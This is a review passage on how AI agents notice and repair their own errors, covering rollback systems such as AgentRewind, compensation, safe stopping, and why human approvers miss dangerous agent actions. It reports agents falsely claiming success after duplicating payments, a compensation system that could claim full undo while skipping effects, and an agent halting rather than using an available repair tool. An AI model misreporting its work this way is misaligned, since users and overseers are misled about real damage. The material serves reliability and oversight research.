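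Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, used a stricter definition. They examined 2,518 runs in programming, terminal work and science, and counted a step as a mistake only if it took the agent off any path that could solve the task. After the first such mistake, agents solved the task in 30.5% of runs and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. When nothing was visibly broken, they noticed it in about one run in seven.

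In this study, the agents that noticed their first mistake more often solved fewer tasks. Programming agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks, because a failing test or a crash report exposed the problem later. Agents doing terminal work usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, though the tasks differed in other ways too. They also found that errors were strongly clustered. In programming, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one.

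Agents do even worse on errors that look like successes. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made in simulated phone, banking and app services. For example, an agent that switches on roaming for the wrong phone line gets a message that the change succeeded. Twelve models then resumed work from just after each error. To count as recovered, a model had to undo the error, leave other protected data intact and finish the task. If there was a customer, it also had to tell them about the error.

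The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, did this in 16% of its runs, and the average across all models was 2%. These rates are low partly because some errors had no fix. Dokme and colleagues demonstrated a repair for 57 of the 129 errors, proved that 15 were impossible to repair, and could not determine whether the rest were repairable. Most models were also continuing another model's work, and its errors may be harder to correct than their own.

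*SecondChance* also shows that an agent can pass a task's own test without repairing its error. In one group of tasks, 40 of the 84 runs that passed left the original error in place, including cases of a duplicate payment. Dokme and colleagues also examined the recovery window by checking 30 runs state by state. They could pinpoint the moment when repair became impossible in nine runs, and each time it was the mistaken action itself, so later self-checking could not have helped. Another 14 errors were still repairable at the end of the run.

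### Errors with later work built on them

An error can also become harder to repair as the agent builds on it. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GUI-RobustEval, a set of 1,216 cases taken from real failures of desktop agents. Experts found the step that caused each failure and corrected any unrelated mistakes before it. An agent then took over up to five steps after the error. Qwen3-VL-Plus, the best of the commercial agents tested, completed 46.1% of tasks when it took over one step after the error and 33.5% when it took over five steps after it.

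The same agent recognised the error on takeover in 65.4% of cases, compared with 33.9% for GPT 5.1. Recovery also depended on how well the agent carried out its actions. GPT 5.1 completed 16.5% of tasks when it took over one step after an error. Completion rose to 44.2% when a smaller model, Jedi-7B, handled the clicking, although recognition barely changed (34.6%). Some apparent failures of self-correction therefore come from poor mouse control. Agents had much more difficulty recovering from bad plans and misjudged progress than from slips such as a wrong click.

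In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) used tasks that averaged more than 60 steps, often across several applications, and had each agent resume its own failed runs up to 25 steps after the decisive error. GPT 5.5 noticed something wrong in 37.7% of these restarts and recovered in 21.7%, although it completes 85% of the tasks from a clean start. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed something wrong in 33.1% and recovered in 23.7%. These agents had already failed to repair the same errors once, so the rates should not be read as r for all errors.

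When the error was 25 steps back, none of the six agents recovered in any case. They could see only their latest 20 screenshots, which no longer showed the error, so a better memory might help. In two thirds of the attempts that crossed applications, the agents never went back to the application where the error began. They corrected the symptom on the screen instead, much as the tidying agent edited a dozen files to fit its mistaken deletion.

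### Recovery skills that agents have but do not use

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) found that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made their answers worse. Later experiments have tested whether models lack the ability to correct themselves or fail to use it.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compares how well models correct the same wrong statement when it appears in the user's message and when it appears in their own answer. Tsui calls the relative drop in accuracy from the first case to the second the model's blind spot, so a model that falls from 80% to 28% has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models without extended reasoning was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, so the models were evidently already able to correct many of these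 errors. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples, which rarely show anyone making a mistake and then correcting it.

The result is less encouraging for errors that models make naturally. When Tsui took errors that models had left uncorrected in their own answers and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The large blind spot appeared in tests with planted errors, many of them trivial. For natural errors, lacking the knowledge to recognize the mistake may well be the bigger problem.

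*Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments that agents that had gone off course rarely returned to an earlier sound state on their own. Explicit instructions to do so raised their success by about 18 percentage points on average. But with this kind of recovery added, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success on whole tasks rose only from 70.3% to 71.8%, which is within the variation between runs.

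Hints can show which step of recovery an agent struggles with. Hu and colleagues found that telling agents where an error was helped nearly three times as much as telling them only that one existed, which suggests that finding the error was the main obstacle. In *SecondChance*, knowing the location made almost no difference to most models. On the phone and banking tasks, the twelve models together corrected 9 errors in 455 runs without help, 14 when told the location, and 54 when given a repair plan. Only GPT-6.1-sol improved with each extra piece of information, from 24% of errors corrected without help to 42% with a plan. It seems that weaker models often cannot work out a repair even when told where the error is.

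Too much self-checking also hurts performance. Bu and colleagues trained a small model on data with varying proportions of error-and-correction steps and got the best results when these steps made up 10% of the total. At 30%, the model did worse than with none.

### Whether recovery keeps pace with longer tasks

Longer tasks demand more of an agent's ability to notice and repair its errors. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in METR's original measurements, the length of task that agents could complete doubled every four months. The trend seems solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although the task lengths themselves could change by a factor of more than two.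 Anthropic's figures on uninterrupted work showed that people are also letting agents run for longer.

In the simple formula, an agent can complete a task twice as long with the same chance of success only if its rate of unrepaired errors, e × (1 − r), halves. If the error rate e stayed the same, the recovery rate r would have to rise from 55% to about 94% in a year to keep up with task lengths that double every four months, and no test has shown a rise that steep.

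The clearest comparison over time is between the two Claude models in ReInBench, which Anthropic released about seven months apart in 2025. Unrepaired errors per trace fell by a factor of three, close to the 3.4-fold growth in task length over the same period if task length doubles every four months. Making fewer errors contributed a factor of 1.9 and better recovery a factor of 1.6. Recovery therefore improved at less than half the pace needed to offset the growth in task length by itself. This is one pair of models on fairly short tasks, and their traces did not cover exactly the same tasks.

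Newer models are not steadily better at recovering from errors. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, made tool calls fail for five recent OpenAI models. When the agents lost their login and were told the cause plainly, GPT-5.5 recovered in 76% of trials, GPT-5.6 Sol in 92%, GPT-6 Sol in 85% and the larger GPT-6 Astra in 75%. Given the margins of error, these figures show no trend. When the message also told the agent to run a terminal command, which it could not do, GPT-6 Astra's recovery fell to 6%, compared with 58% for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra usually stopped and left the repair to the user, although it had a login tool that would have worked. Stopping is a failure in this test, but it is much safer than carrying on with an unnoticed error.

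More capable agents tend to recover better from errors, but their recovery lags far behind their ordinary performance. Hu and colleagues tested six agents, whose success rates from a clean start ranged from 5.1% to 85.0%, while the share of inherited errors they noticed ranged only from about 20% to 38%. This comparison exaggerates the lag, because the best agents' few remaining failures are probably the hardest ones.

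A training experiment in the same study avoids this problem by testing one model on the same errors. When Hu and colleagues trained a Qwen model on more examples of successful work, its success rate from a clean start rose from 9.2% to 13.8%, but its recovery rate stayed at 0.35%. Training on examples of recovery raised the recovery rate by about ten percentage points. So far, recovery appears to be improving more slowly than the tasks people delegate are getting longer, and developers will probably have to train for recovery directly if they want it to catch up.

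## Undoing damage: rollback, compensation and safe stopping

If a copy of the earlier state exists, an agent that cannot work out how to repair its mistake may be able to restore the copy instead, which takes much less understanding than rebuilding what was lost. But copies cover only some of what an agent can damage, so other ways of recovering matter too.

### Four kinds of recovery

Repairing forward means taking further actions to correct the present state. To rewrite the deleted settings, the tidying agent would have to know what they should contain, and that information would have to still exist somewhere. Most of the self-recovery tests described so far measured this kind of recovery.

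Rollback returns a system to a saved checkpoint. It works only if the checkpoint predates the error and includes everything the error affected. It also discards any good work done since the checkpoint.

Compensation means taking a new action to offset an effect that cannot be reversed, as a refund offsets a payment. It requires a record of what happened, a suitable offsetting action, and the details needed to carry it out, such as a payment reference. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stresses that compensation is a separate operation that needs its own permission, can fail, and does not erase the original action.

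A system stops safely when it halts in a state where waiting does no further damage. Such a state has to exist, the system has to be able to reach it, and a person usually has to take over afterwards. Stopping does not repair existing damage, but it prevents new damage while someone works out what to do.

### AgentRewind

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe a system that lets an agent return to an earlier point in a task and try again. It works as follows:

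1. AgentRewind records the agent's context (the instructions, messages and tool results the model works from) together with the files in its working folder. Each checkpoint pairs the two, so the agent's record of its work always matches the files.
2. If the agent judges that its current approach has failed, it can ask for a list of up to 80 checkpoints, with a summary of what happened after each, and choose one.
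3. The agent writes a note for its restored self, for example about which theories proved wrong and what to try instead.
4. AgentRewind restores the files and the context to the chosen checkpoint, adds the notes from all failed attempts, and lets the agent continue. It reads the steps before the checkpoint from a log and does not run them again, so a network request among them does not go out twice.

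Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on MettleBench, a set of 82 long engineering tasks that they adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task has a hidden checklist of 5 to 12 requirements. When the agent submits its work, a program reports the first unmet requirement. The run fails if five submissions in a row fail on the same requirement. The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

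| Strategy | What happens | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | The agent carries on from its current files and context | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart | The agent starts again from the beginning, with a record of its earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Safety review | The agent continues, but a second model can block any action beforehand | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | The agent can continue or return to a checkpoint | 87.8% | 51.2% |

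AgentRewind did best with both models, although its lead over restarting with GPT-5.4 mini was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

One task shows why going back partway can work better than either continuing or restarting. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library for astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files, six of which were deliberately malformed and had to stay unchanged. The agent ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote all six with valid images. When it could only continue, it made new malformed files, but their contents did not match the originals. When it had to restart, it got the originals back but lost its finished repairs, and none of its 26 restarts met every requirement. With AgentRewind, it returned to just before the catalogue step, kept the repairs, and used the right setting.

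The poor result for safety review shows that a crude reviewer can nearly halve a capable agent's success rate, but it doesn't show how much damage a good reviewer would prevent. The reviewer tested was a small model with about 4 billion parameters, and the system blocked an action whenever it couldn't read the reviewer's reply. MettleBench also gives no direct credit for preventing harm. In one case the reviewer stopped the agent from rewriting a reference file that the agent had been told to leave alone, which was probably the right decision.

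Zhuang and colleagues also tested AgentRewind with GPT-5.4, removing one part at a time. Success fell from 87.8% to 65.9% when they restored the files but not the context, to 51.2% when they left out the notes, and to 43.9% when they restored the context but not the files. The last two results are worse than continuing without a rollback. When only the context is restored, the agent has to work among file changes it has no record of making.

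MettleBench probably favours rollback because, as Zhuang and colleagues point out, many of its tasks involve operations that the tools themselves cannot undo, such as dropping a column from a database. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers designed, AgentRewind completed 83.1% of tasks, compared with 78.7% for continuing and 70.8% for restarting. Its lead over continuing was 4.4 percentage points, compared with 25.6 on MettleBench. A checkpoint also does not guarantee recovery. When Zhuang and colleagues let the agent try again from the same state in 50 runs that had already failed, it completed 30% of them with AgentRewind and 8% without.

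### When to go back, and what to remember

AgentRewind relies on the agent to decide when to roll back, but the agent may not realise that anything is wrong. On MettleBench, failed submissions alerted it, but much real work has no such checks. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called Rollback-Induced Reflection. The agent can request a rollback, but a separate controller decides whether to grant it. The controller also reviews the agent's work every four to eight steps, or sooner if the previous review raised concerns. It uses the same language model as the agent, with different instructions.

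In one task, an agent tried to read a spreadsheet with one unavailable tool after another and never requested a rollback. A scheduled review found that the attempts were producing no new information and rolled the agent back four steps. It then extracted the text another way and answered correctly. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might have succeeded without a rollback, because the failed commands had not changed anything.

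To decide how far to roll back, the controller first finds the stretch of work that probably contains the mistake. It then looks in that stretch for the latest checkpoint without the cause of the failure, to keep as much good work as possible.

The method is also stricter than AgentRewind about what the agent may remember. The method keeps the goal, facts about the environment, a history of what earlier attempts achieved, and an analysis of the latest failure. It leaves out claims about the current state, because the rollback may have made them false. An agent that returns to a point before it picked up a key should remember where the key was, but not that it has the key.

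Yu and colleagues tested these choices on ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments. With the model DeepSeek-V3, the full method completed 76.8% of tasks. Completion fell to 73.4% when only the agent could trigger a review, 70.5% with the memory but no rollback, and 69.4% with rollback but no memory. With the weaker Qwen3-14B, the full method beat each of these versions by less than three percentage points. A controller that uses the same model as the agent probably has some of the same blind spots.

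A false memory can also make a correct rollback fail. In a simulated household, an agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. It first picked up a hand towel. With its only hand full, it could not pick up anything else, and the simulation returned only "Nothing happens." The controller attributed the failure to the objects, and the memory recorded that the agent could not pick up the cloth it needed. The fourth rollback went back far enough to empty the agent's hand, but the agent picked up the towel again. After nine rollbacks, it ran out of steps.

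### What a checkpoint cannot restore

AgentRewind restores only the working folder, and it skips some files there, such as those containing passwords. It does not undo network requests, calls to outside services or changes in programs running elsewhere. Rollback-Induced Reflection has the same limit, and Yu and colleagues note that restoring a checkpoint cannot retract an email.

The agent's owner usually has no control over the outside systems. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tests how agents recover from faults in business software, left checkpoints out of its comparison partly because it could not take snapshots of remote cloud and payment services. Even where rollback is possible, few systems offer it. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

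Suppose an agent at a small firm changes a price in a file, emails a client a quote based on it, and deletes a cloud volume (a rented virtual disk) that it thinks nobody uses. The new price is wrong, and the volume held customers' orders. The table shows what each kind of recovery can do afterwards if the only checkpoint is a copy of the agent's working folder and context.

| Effect | Repairing forward | Returning to the checkpoint | Compensation | Stopping |
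|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed price | Works if the agent can find the old price | Restores the file exactly | Unnecessary | Leaves the wrong price in the file |
| Emailed quote | Cannot unsend it | Does nothing | A correction or a discount, though the client has the first quote | Prevents more emails |
| Deleted volume | Works only if the orders exist elsewhere | Does nothing | Refunds for customers whose orders are lost | Prevents more deletions |

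Returning to the checkpoint could even make the email problem worse. The agent's context would go back to before it sent the quote, so unless its note mentions the email, it may send the client a second quote that contradicts the first without explanation.

The firm could recover the volume if it had arranged for this beforehand. A snapshot held by the cloud provider would restore the orders up to the time it was taken. A rule that keeps deleted volumes for a week would give the firm that long to restore everything, instead of almost no time. The firm could also delay outgoing emails by ten minutes, though this helps only if someone notices the wrong price in that time.

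### Compensation in practice

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that compensates for an agent's actions when a task fails. A program separate from the agent logs every tool call. When a call fails, the program retries it if the fault looks temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the job. If that fails too, it reverses each completed action in the log, starting with the most recent because later actions may depend on earlier ones. For example, it reverses "book flight" by running "cancel flight" with the confirmation number from the original booking.

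In one test, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. With RAC, the agent cancelled them in two of three runs. Ordinary agents failed in all three runs, even when told to clean up after themselves. This is weak evidence, because there were few runs and because RAC failed in all three when Perera and colleagues switched to GPT-5.4, a stronger model.

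RAC also treats a tool as having no side effects if it cannot find a reverse action for that tool. It might therefore skip the emailed quote and still report that it had undone everything.

Compensating too readily is also a problem. Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans a whole task in advance, including how to compensate for each step. On a scheduling task with a permanent fault and no spending limit, SagaLLM kept replanning and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. Perera and colleagues had to modify SagaLLM's code to make it run, so the original might have behaved differently. If each compensation had been a real cancellation with a fee, the recovery would have cost far more than the fault.

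### Stopping without leaving a mess

Stopping an agent in the middle of an action can cause harm. Sah and colleagues interrupted agents using Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 at different moments in four tasks that involved several linked changes, such as altering a database and its records together. The table covers only runs in which the agent completed the same task when nothing went wrong.

| Moment of the fault | Recovery by retrying | Recovery by checking first, then retrying |
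|---|---|---|
| Before the change began | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the confirmation arrived | 43% | 75% |

All the recoveries from interruptions partway through came from one task, where a check showed that a new service was already running and the agent only had to redirect traffic to it. In another task, a lock file left by the interrupted program blocked the agent. A stop button that cuts an agent off at an arbitrary moment may therefore leave a system in a state that the agent cannot repair. It is safer to let the current action finish, or cancel it cleanly, before stopping. For machines that move, trying to reach a safe state can itself injure someone, as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after a collision in 2023.

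Stopping can also leave necessary work undone. Zhu and colleagues give the example of an agent that has created an invoice but has not told the customer. They tested a planner that advised agents whether to check, wait, retry, compensate, continue with unrelated work or hand over to a person. Agents with this advice verifiably completed 30 of 58 tasks, compared with 9 of 58 for agents that had only the evidence. A separate check blocked unsafe actions in both groups. Zhu and colleagues gave the planner a list of everything that might have happened to each request, an advantage it would rarely have in practice.

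### How a recovery step does harm

Retrying is the simplest recovery step, but it can be dangerous. If an agent charges a customer's card and gets no reply, the payment may have failed, or it may have gone through and the reply was lost. In the second case, retrying charges the customer twice. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on faults like this in simulated services for payments, email, software deployment and other work.

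When a reply was lost, the six strongest models checked whether the action had taken effect before repeating it, and duplicated it in only 0.5% of cases. But when the first request was still on its way, the check found nothing, so they often sent another, and both took effect in 56% of cases. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before trying again still produced a duplicate. Across the whole study, agents reported success in 90% of the cases where they had duplicated something. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was still charged twice.

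The most effective remedy was to change the services so that idempotency keys were available for every action that needed them. An idempotency key is a label that the agent attaches to a request so that the service carries it out only once, however many copies arrive. When Li made this change, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% without any change to the models.

People make similar mistakes under pressure. In 2012, engineers at the trading firm Knight Capital made a fault worse by removing new code from the servers where it was working. Undoing one agent's work can also damage another's. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that when several agents work on the same systems, compensating for one agent's actions may require coordination with the others. If a second agent has already ordered stock based on the wrong price, correcting the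 price does not cancel the order.

### Noticing the error and protecting the means of recovery

Backups and compensating actions help only after an error is detected. RAC starts its recovery when a tool reports a fault or a check written by the user finds one. The email with the wrong quote went out normally, so RAC would respond only if someone had written a check for that error. Li also tested a fault in which the network delivered a request twice but reported an ordinary success. The six strongest models produced duplicates in 74% of these cases. Only a key attached to the request in advance could have prevented the duplicates, because there was no error message to prompt a repair.

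Late detection also makes rollback harder. The programmer in the tidying example could restore the whole project two days later, but would lose two days of work. Restoring only the settings folder would save that work, but the programmer would still have to reverse the agent's edits to a dozen other files. If the system kept backups for only one day, neither restore would be possible.

The agent also has to be unable to delete the backups. An agent that deletes a volume it has classified as unused may delete the volume's backups for the same reason, and some accidents have destroyed both. Suppose a backup fails 1% of the time by itself, but one mistaken deletion in five also takes the backup. The firm will recover from only about 79% of mistaken deletions, not the 99% it might expect from the backup's own failure rate. Removing the agent's permission to delete the backup would help far more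 than making the backup more reliable.

Zhuang and colleagues keep AgentRewind's copies outside the working folder, which protects them from an agent that damages only that folder. The copies are still at risk if the agent's account can write to the place where they are stored. It is safer to let the agent request a restore but allow only a separate account to alter or delete copies. Rollback-Induced Reflection applies part of this principle, since its agent can request a rollback but cannot carry one out.

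Compensation also needs a separate account, because a firm may respond to a serious error by first revoking the agent's access. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* proposes that permission to take an action should include permission to compensate for it later. But *Always-On Agents* found no work that tested whether a system could still undo an agent's external effects once the agent's permission had lapsed. A recovery program with its own login could still cancel flights the agent had booked after the agent lost access.

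## Why human supervisors catch fewer errors as automation does more

When an agent does not repair its own error and nothing triggers a rollback, only the human fallback can prevent the loss. That person has to notice the error, work out what happened and correct it before the recovery window closes. Human-factors researchers have spent decades measuring how automation affects these steps, mostly in aviation and process control. Their results are relevant to the miss probability m, although few of the experiments measured m itself.

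### From a rare failure to a late rescue

A good automatic system gives its supervisor almost nothing to notice, and people cannot watch such a system effectively for long, as Bainbridge noted. They become even less likely to notice problems when they rely on an automated aid. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a blog post about supervising coding agents, cites a 1999 flight-simulation experiment by Skitka and colleagues, in which people with an aid missed 41% of problems when it failed to warn them, while people without one missed 3%. Assuming people respond to every warning, such an aid reduces the number of missed problems only if it misses fewer than about one in fourteen.

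Inattentive supervisors also lose situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what a system is doing and will do next. To choose an action, people have to take in the current state, and they remember what they worked out themselves better than what they only read. When the system chooses instead, supervisors lose both benefits, and if something goes wrong, they have to reconstruct the situation before they can act.

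Supervisors may also correct errors slowly or clumsily because, as Bainbridge argued, manual skill fades without use. In *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, Veitch, Dybvik and colleagues (2022) interviewed five navigators on two Norwegian ferries that can cross at the press of a few buttons. The navigators saw themselves as a "backup" that takes over when needed. The nine designers and researchers also interviewed tended to discount the skill and improvisation that such takeovers demand.

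A supervisor who notices an error late, has to work out what has happened and is out of practice may take several times as long to correct it as someone who was already in control, but the time available for recovery does not increase.

### The lumberjack effect

A higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails. Human-factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the higher a tree is, the harder it falls. The main evidence for it is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, whose group published the meta-analysis, defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), where "DOA" stands for degree of automation.

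The experiments used very different tasks and measures, and few reported effect sizes, so the team worked with ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the versions of the system from least to most automated. A version ranked higher if it did more of the work at one of the four stages from acquiring information to carrying out the action, or if it helped at later or additional stages. The team then ranked the participants' results under each version, treating two results as tied unless they differed significantly. For each experiment, they calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical). The table shows the averages.

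| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

Three of the four correlations were statistically significant, and the one for workload narrowly missed. The evidence is more limited for failures than for routine work. Five of the nine experiments on return-to-manual performance found that it worsened with more automation. For situation awareness, five experiments found a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement. In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students.

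Ranking the results also removes the size of an effect. A correlation of −0.34 means that people tended to do worse after a failure when the automation had been doing more, but they might have been one second slower or might have missed every failure, so m can't be calculated from it. The experiments also mostly varied how much the automation did, whereas the argument that better reliability can raise risk depends on how m changes as errors become rarer.

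The negative effects were strongest when automation went from analysing information to selecting actions, as when a medical system goes from diagnosing a patient to recommending the treatment. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the correlation rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for return-to-manual performance, which is how people performed after a breakdown. The team's explanation is that people who still choose the action keep up with the situation. However, they looked for this boundary only after seeing the data, and the −0.90 seems to come from just two experiments, because the other four did not report return-to-manual performance.

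Earlier experiments had led some researchers to recommend medium levels of automation as the best compromise, the opposite of the proposal to skip the middle levels in cars. The meta-analysis supports neither as a general rule. It found that more automation tended to improve routine work but worsen people's performance when the automation failed, and it found no level that brought the benefit without the harm. But Kendall's tau detects only a consistent rise or fall. An experiment in which people performed worst at a middle level could score close to zero, so the averages cannot rule out that performance is worst at middle levels.

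### The dispute over professional crews

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect on licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Eight crews of three worked through realistic procedures at four degrees of automation, from manual work to a computer system that carried out much of the procedure. In each scenario a pressure relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to close another valve to stop the plant losing coolant. With more automation, the crews did not handle the fault any worse, their workload did not fall, and their measured situation awareness improved.

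Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test because the valve failed but the computer system that supported the crew never did. A system that helps people manage faults might well help them handle a stuck valve, but that is little evidence of what happens when the system itself gives wrong advice. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance during failures.

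They also questioned how Jamieson and Skraaning had measured situation awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated the importance of various plant readings, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. But an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. As automation increased, the operators reported more difficulty working with the system and keeping track of events, which is consistent with the lumberjack effect. The experiment also had only eight crews, so it could have missed a real effect on performance.

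Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios, which greatly increased the analysis's statistical power, and still found no effect on response time or task performance. They could also point to an earlier experiment that did measure routine work. In that experiment, which they had reported in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting how people handled failures. However, the participants were mostly engineers working alone, and the published statistics suggest there were only six.

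Skraaning and Jamieson reopened the dispute in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), arguing that researchers define automation failure too narrowly. Most experiments switch the automation off or make it miss something without explanation. In aviation accidents, the automation has often worked as designed but acted on false readings from a faulty sensor. Under their broader definition, a stuck valve that stops an automated procedure is a realistic failure.

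Fifteen commentaries followed. One critic accepted that the valve was a fair test but agreed with the other objections. The critic added that crews who had already met a stuck valve would hardly be surprised by another. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that the solution was far from obvious and some crews never found it. Another commentator thought the operators' complaints deserved more weight, and suggested statistical methods that can measure evidence both for and against "no effect". None of the commentaries defended the narrow range of failures that experimenters usually simulate.

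The nuclear results are good evidence that automation does not always weaken a professional crew's response to trouble in the plant. They are much weaker evidence about how well a supervisor catches the automation's own mistakes, which is what m measures for a semi-autonomous system. The meta-analysis addresses that question more directly, but relies mainly on students doing simplified tasks. Nobody has shown how large the lumberjack effect is among experienced professionals.

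### Slower rescue in simulated air traffic control

A larger experiment did make the automation itself fail. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) asked 204 students to direct simulated air traffic and prevent conflicts, in which two aircraft would come too close together. For half the students, the system highlighted every pair of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the students decided which pairs needed action. For the other half, the system resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher. The second system therefore selected actions instead of only analysing information, and it was also granted more autonomy.

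Each student faced 30 conflicts over an hour and a half. Both systems handled 24 correctly and missed the same six, which the student had to find and resolve. Students with the more automated system took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve the missed conflicts, but they did not resolve significantly fewer of them (p = 0.14).

In the experiment, rescues were slower, but m in the loss formula did not clearly rise. The extra delay would matter more if the recovery window were shorter. A 12-second delay would turn a rescue into a miss if a conflict left only 10 seconds to act, but it would be harmless for an error that takes two days to cause damage.

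The students' state of mind also mattered. They were less likely to resolve a missed conflict when they felt more tired or overloaded than usual, and more likely to resolve it when they trusted the automation more than usual. This effect of trust is not what one would expect from complacency. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the students may have trusted the automation more because they had learned to predict its behaviour. Their earlier study had found that more trust made people slower, but they could not reproduce that result.

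The automation also failed often, missing one conflict in five, and the students knew it could fail. Wickens warns in slides for NASA that performance drops most at the first failure, and people usually respond better to later ones. Experiments with repeated failures may therefore underestimate m for a system that fails once a year. This is hard to measure directly because each participant can be surprised only once.

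### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 216 passengers and 12 crew. The official account is the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau. According to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the captain had left two co-pilots at the controls before the trouble began. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections.

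Neither co-pilot called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed readings, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. Their control inputs took the aircraft outside the limits of safe flight less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, before the captain returned. The aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew neither recognised the stall nor recovered from it. The aircraft hit the ocean within four and a half minutes of cruising at 35,000 feet, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

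Better vigilance would not have saved the flight, because the autopilot's disconnection alerted the crew at once that they had to fly the aircraft. On the China Airlines 747, by contrast, the autopilot masked the loss of engine power until it reached its limit. The co-pilots on this flight then failed to diagnose the problem or control the aircraft. Neither had any training in flying by hand at high altitude, which the BEA listed among the contributing causes. Veitch and colleagues note that guidelines now advise pilots to practise manual flying regularly.

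The accident is better evidence that the pilots had never properly learned a skill than that their skill had faded, though it is often used as an example of fading skill. Automation contributed because it normally did this part of the flying, which made the gap in training easy to overlook. One crash cannot show whether more automation makes flying more dangerous overall, since accident reports do not include the errors that automation prevented.

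### How people approve agents' actions

Users of AI agents often have a different task, approving actions one by one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission requests, and warns that people stop paying close attention. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* reports a share of 97%, citing figures Anthropic published in August 2026. A high approval rate does not prove that people approve without reading. If only one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would reject only that one and approve 99.9%.

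An experiment described in the same post measured attention more directly. Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers do tasks with the agent and secretly replaced one routine request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The share was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and 5% when it appeared after more than 50 requests.

The miss probability m was therefore about 83% at the start and 95% later on. Fatigue made the testers much less likely to catch the command, but most would have missed it anyway. This leaves little room for the complacency valley described earlier, because m can rise from 83% by a factor of at most 1.2. An agent that made half as many dangerous mistakes would so cause less damage even if these testers stopped reading altogether.

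The experiment may exaggerate how careless users are, because the testers worked in isolated environments and had none of their own files at stake. But the planted commands were openly dangerous, while the tidying agent's request to delete "old copies" would look reasonable to anyone who did not check the folder's contents.

Many users avoid the requests. By June 2026, according to the same post, 5% of active users had switched off all approvals, and another 43% had set rules broad enough to have nearly the same effect, such as allowing any command that runs Python. Experienced users let the agent run without approvals in more of their sessions. Anthropic cautions that part of this increase may come from users adjusting the default settings to their preferences, so it does not necessarily mean they have become careless.

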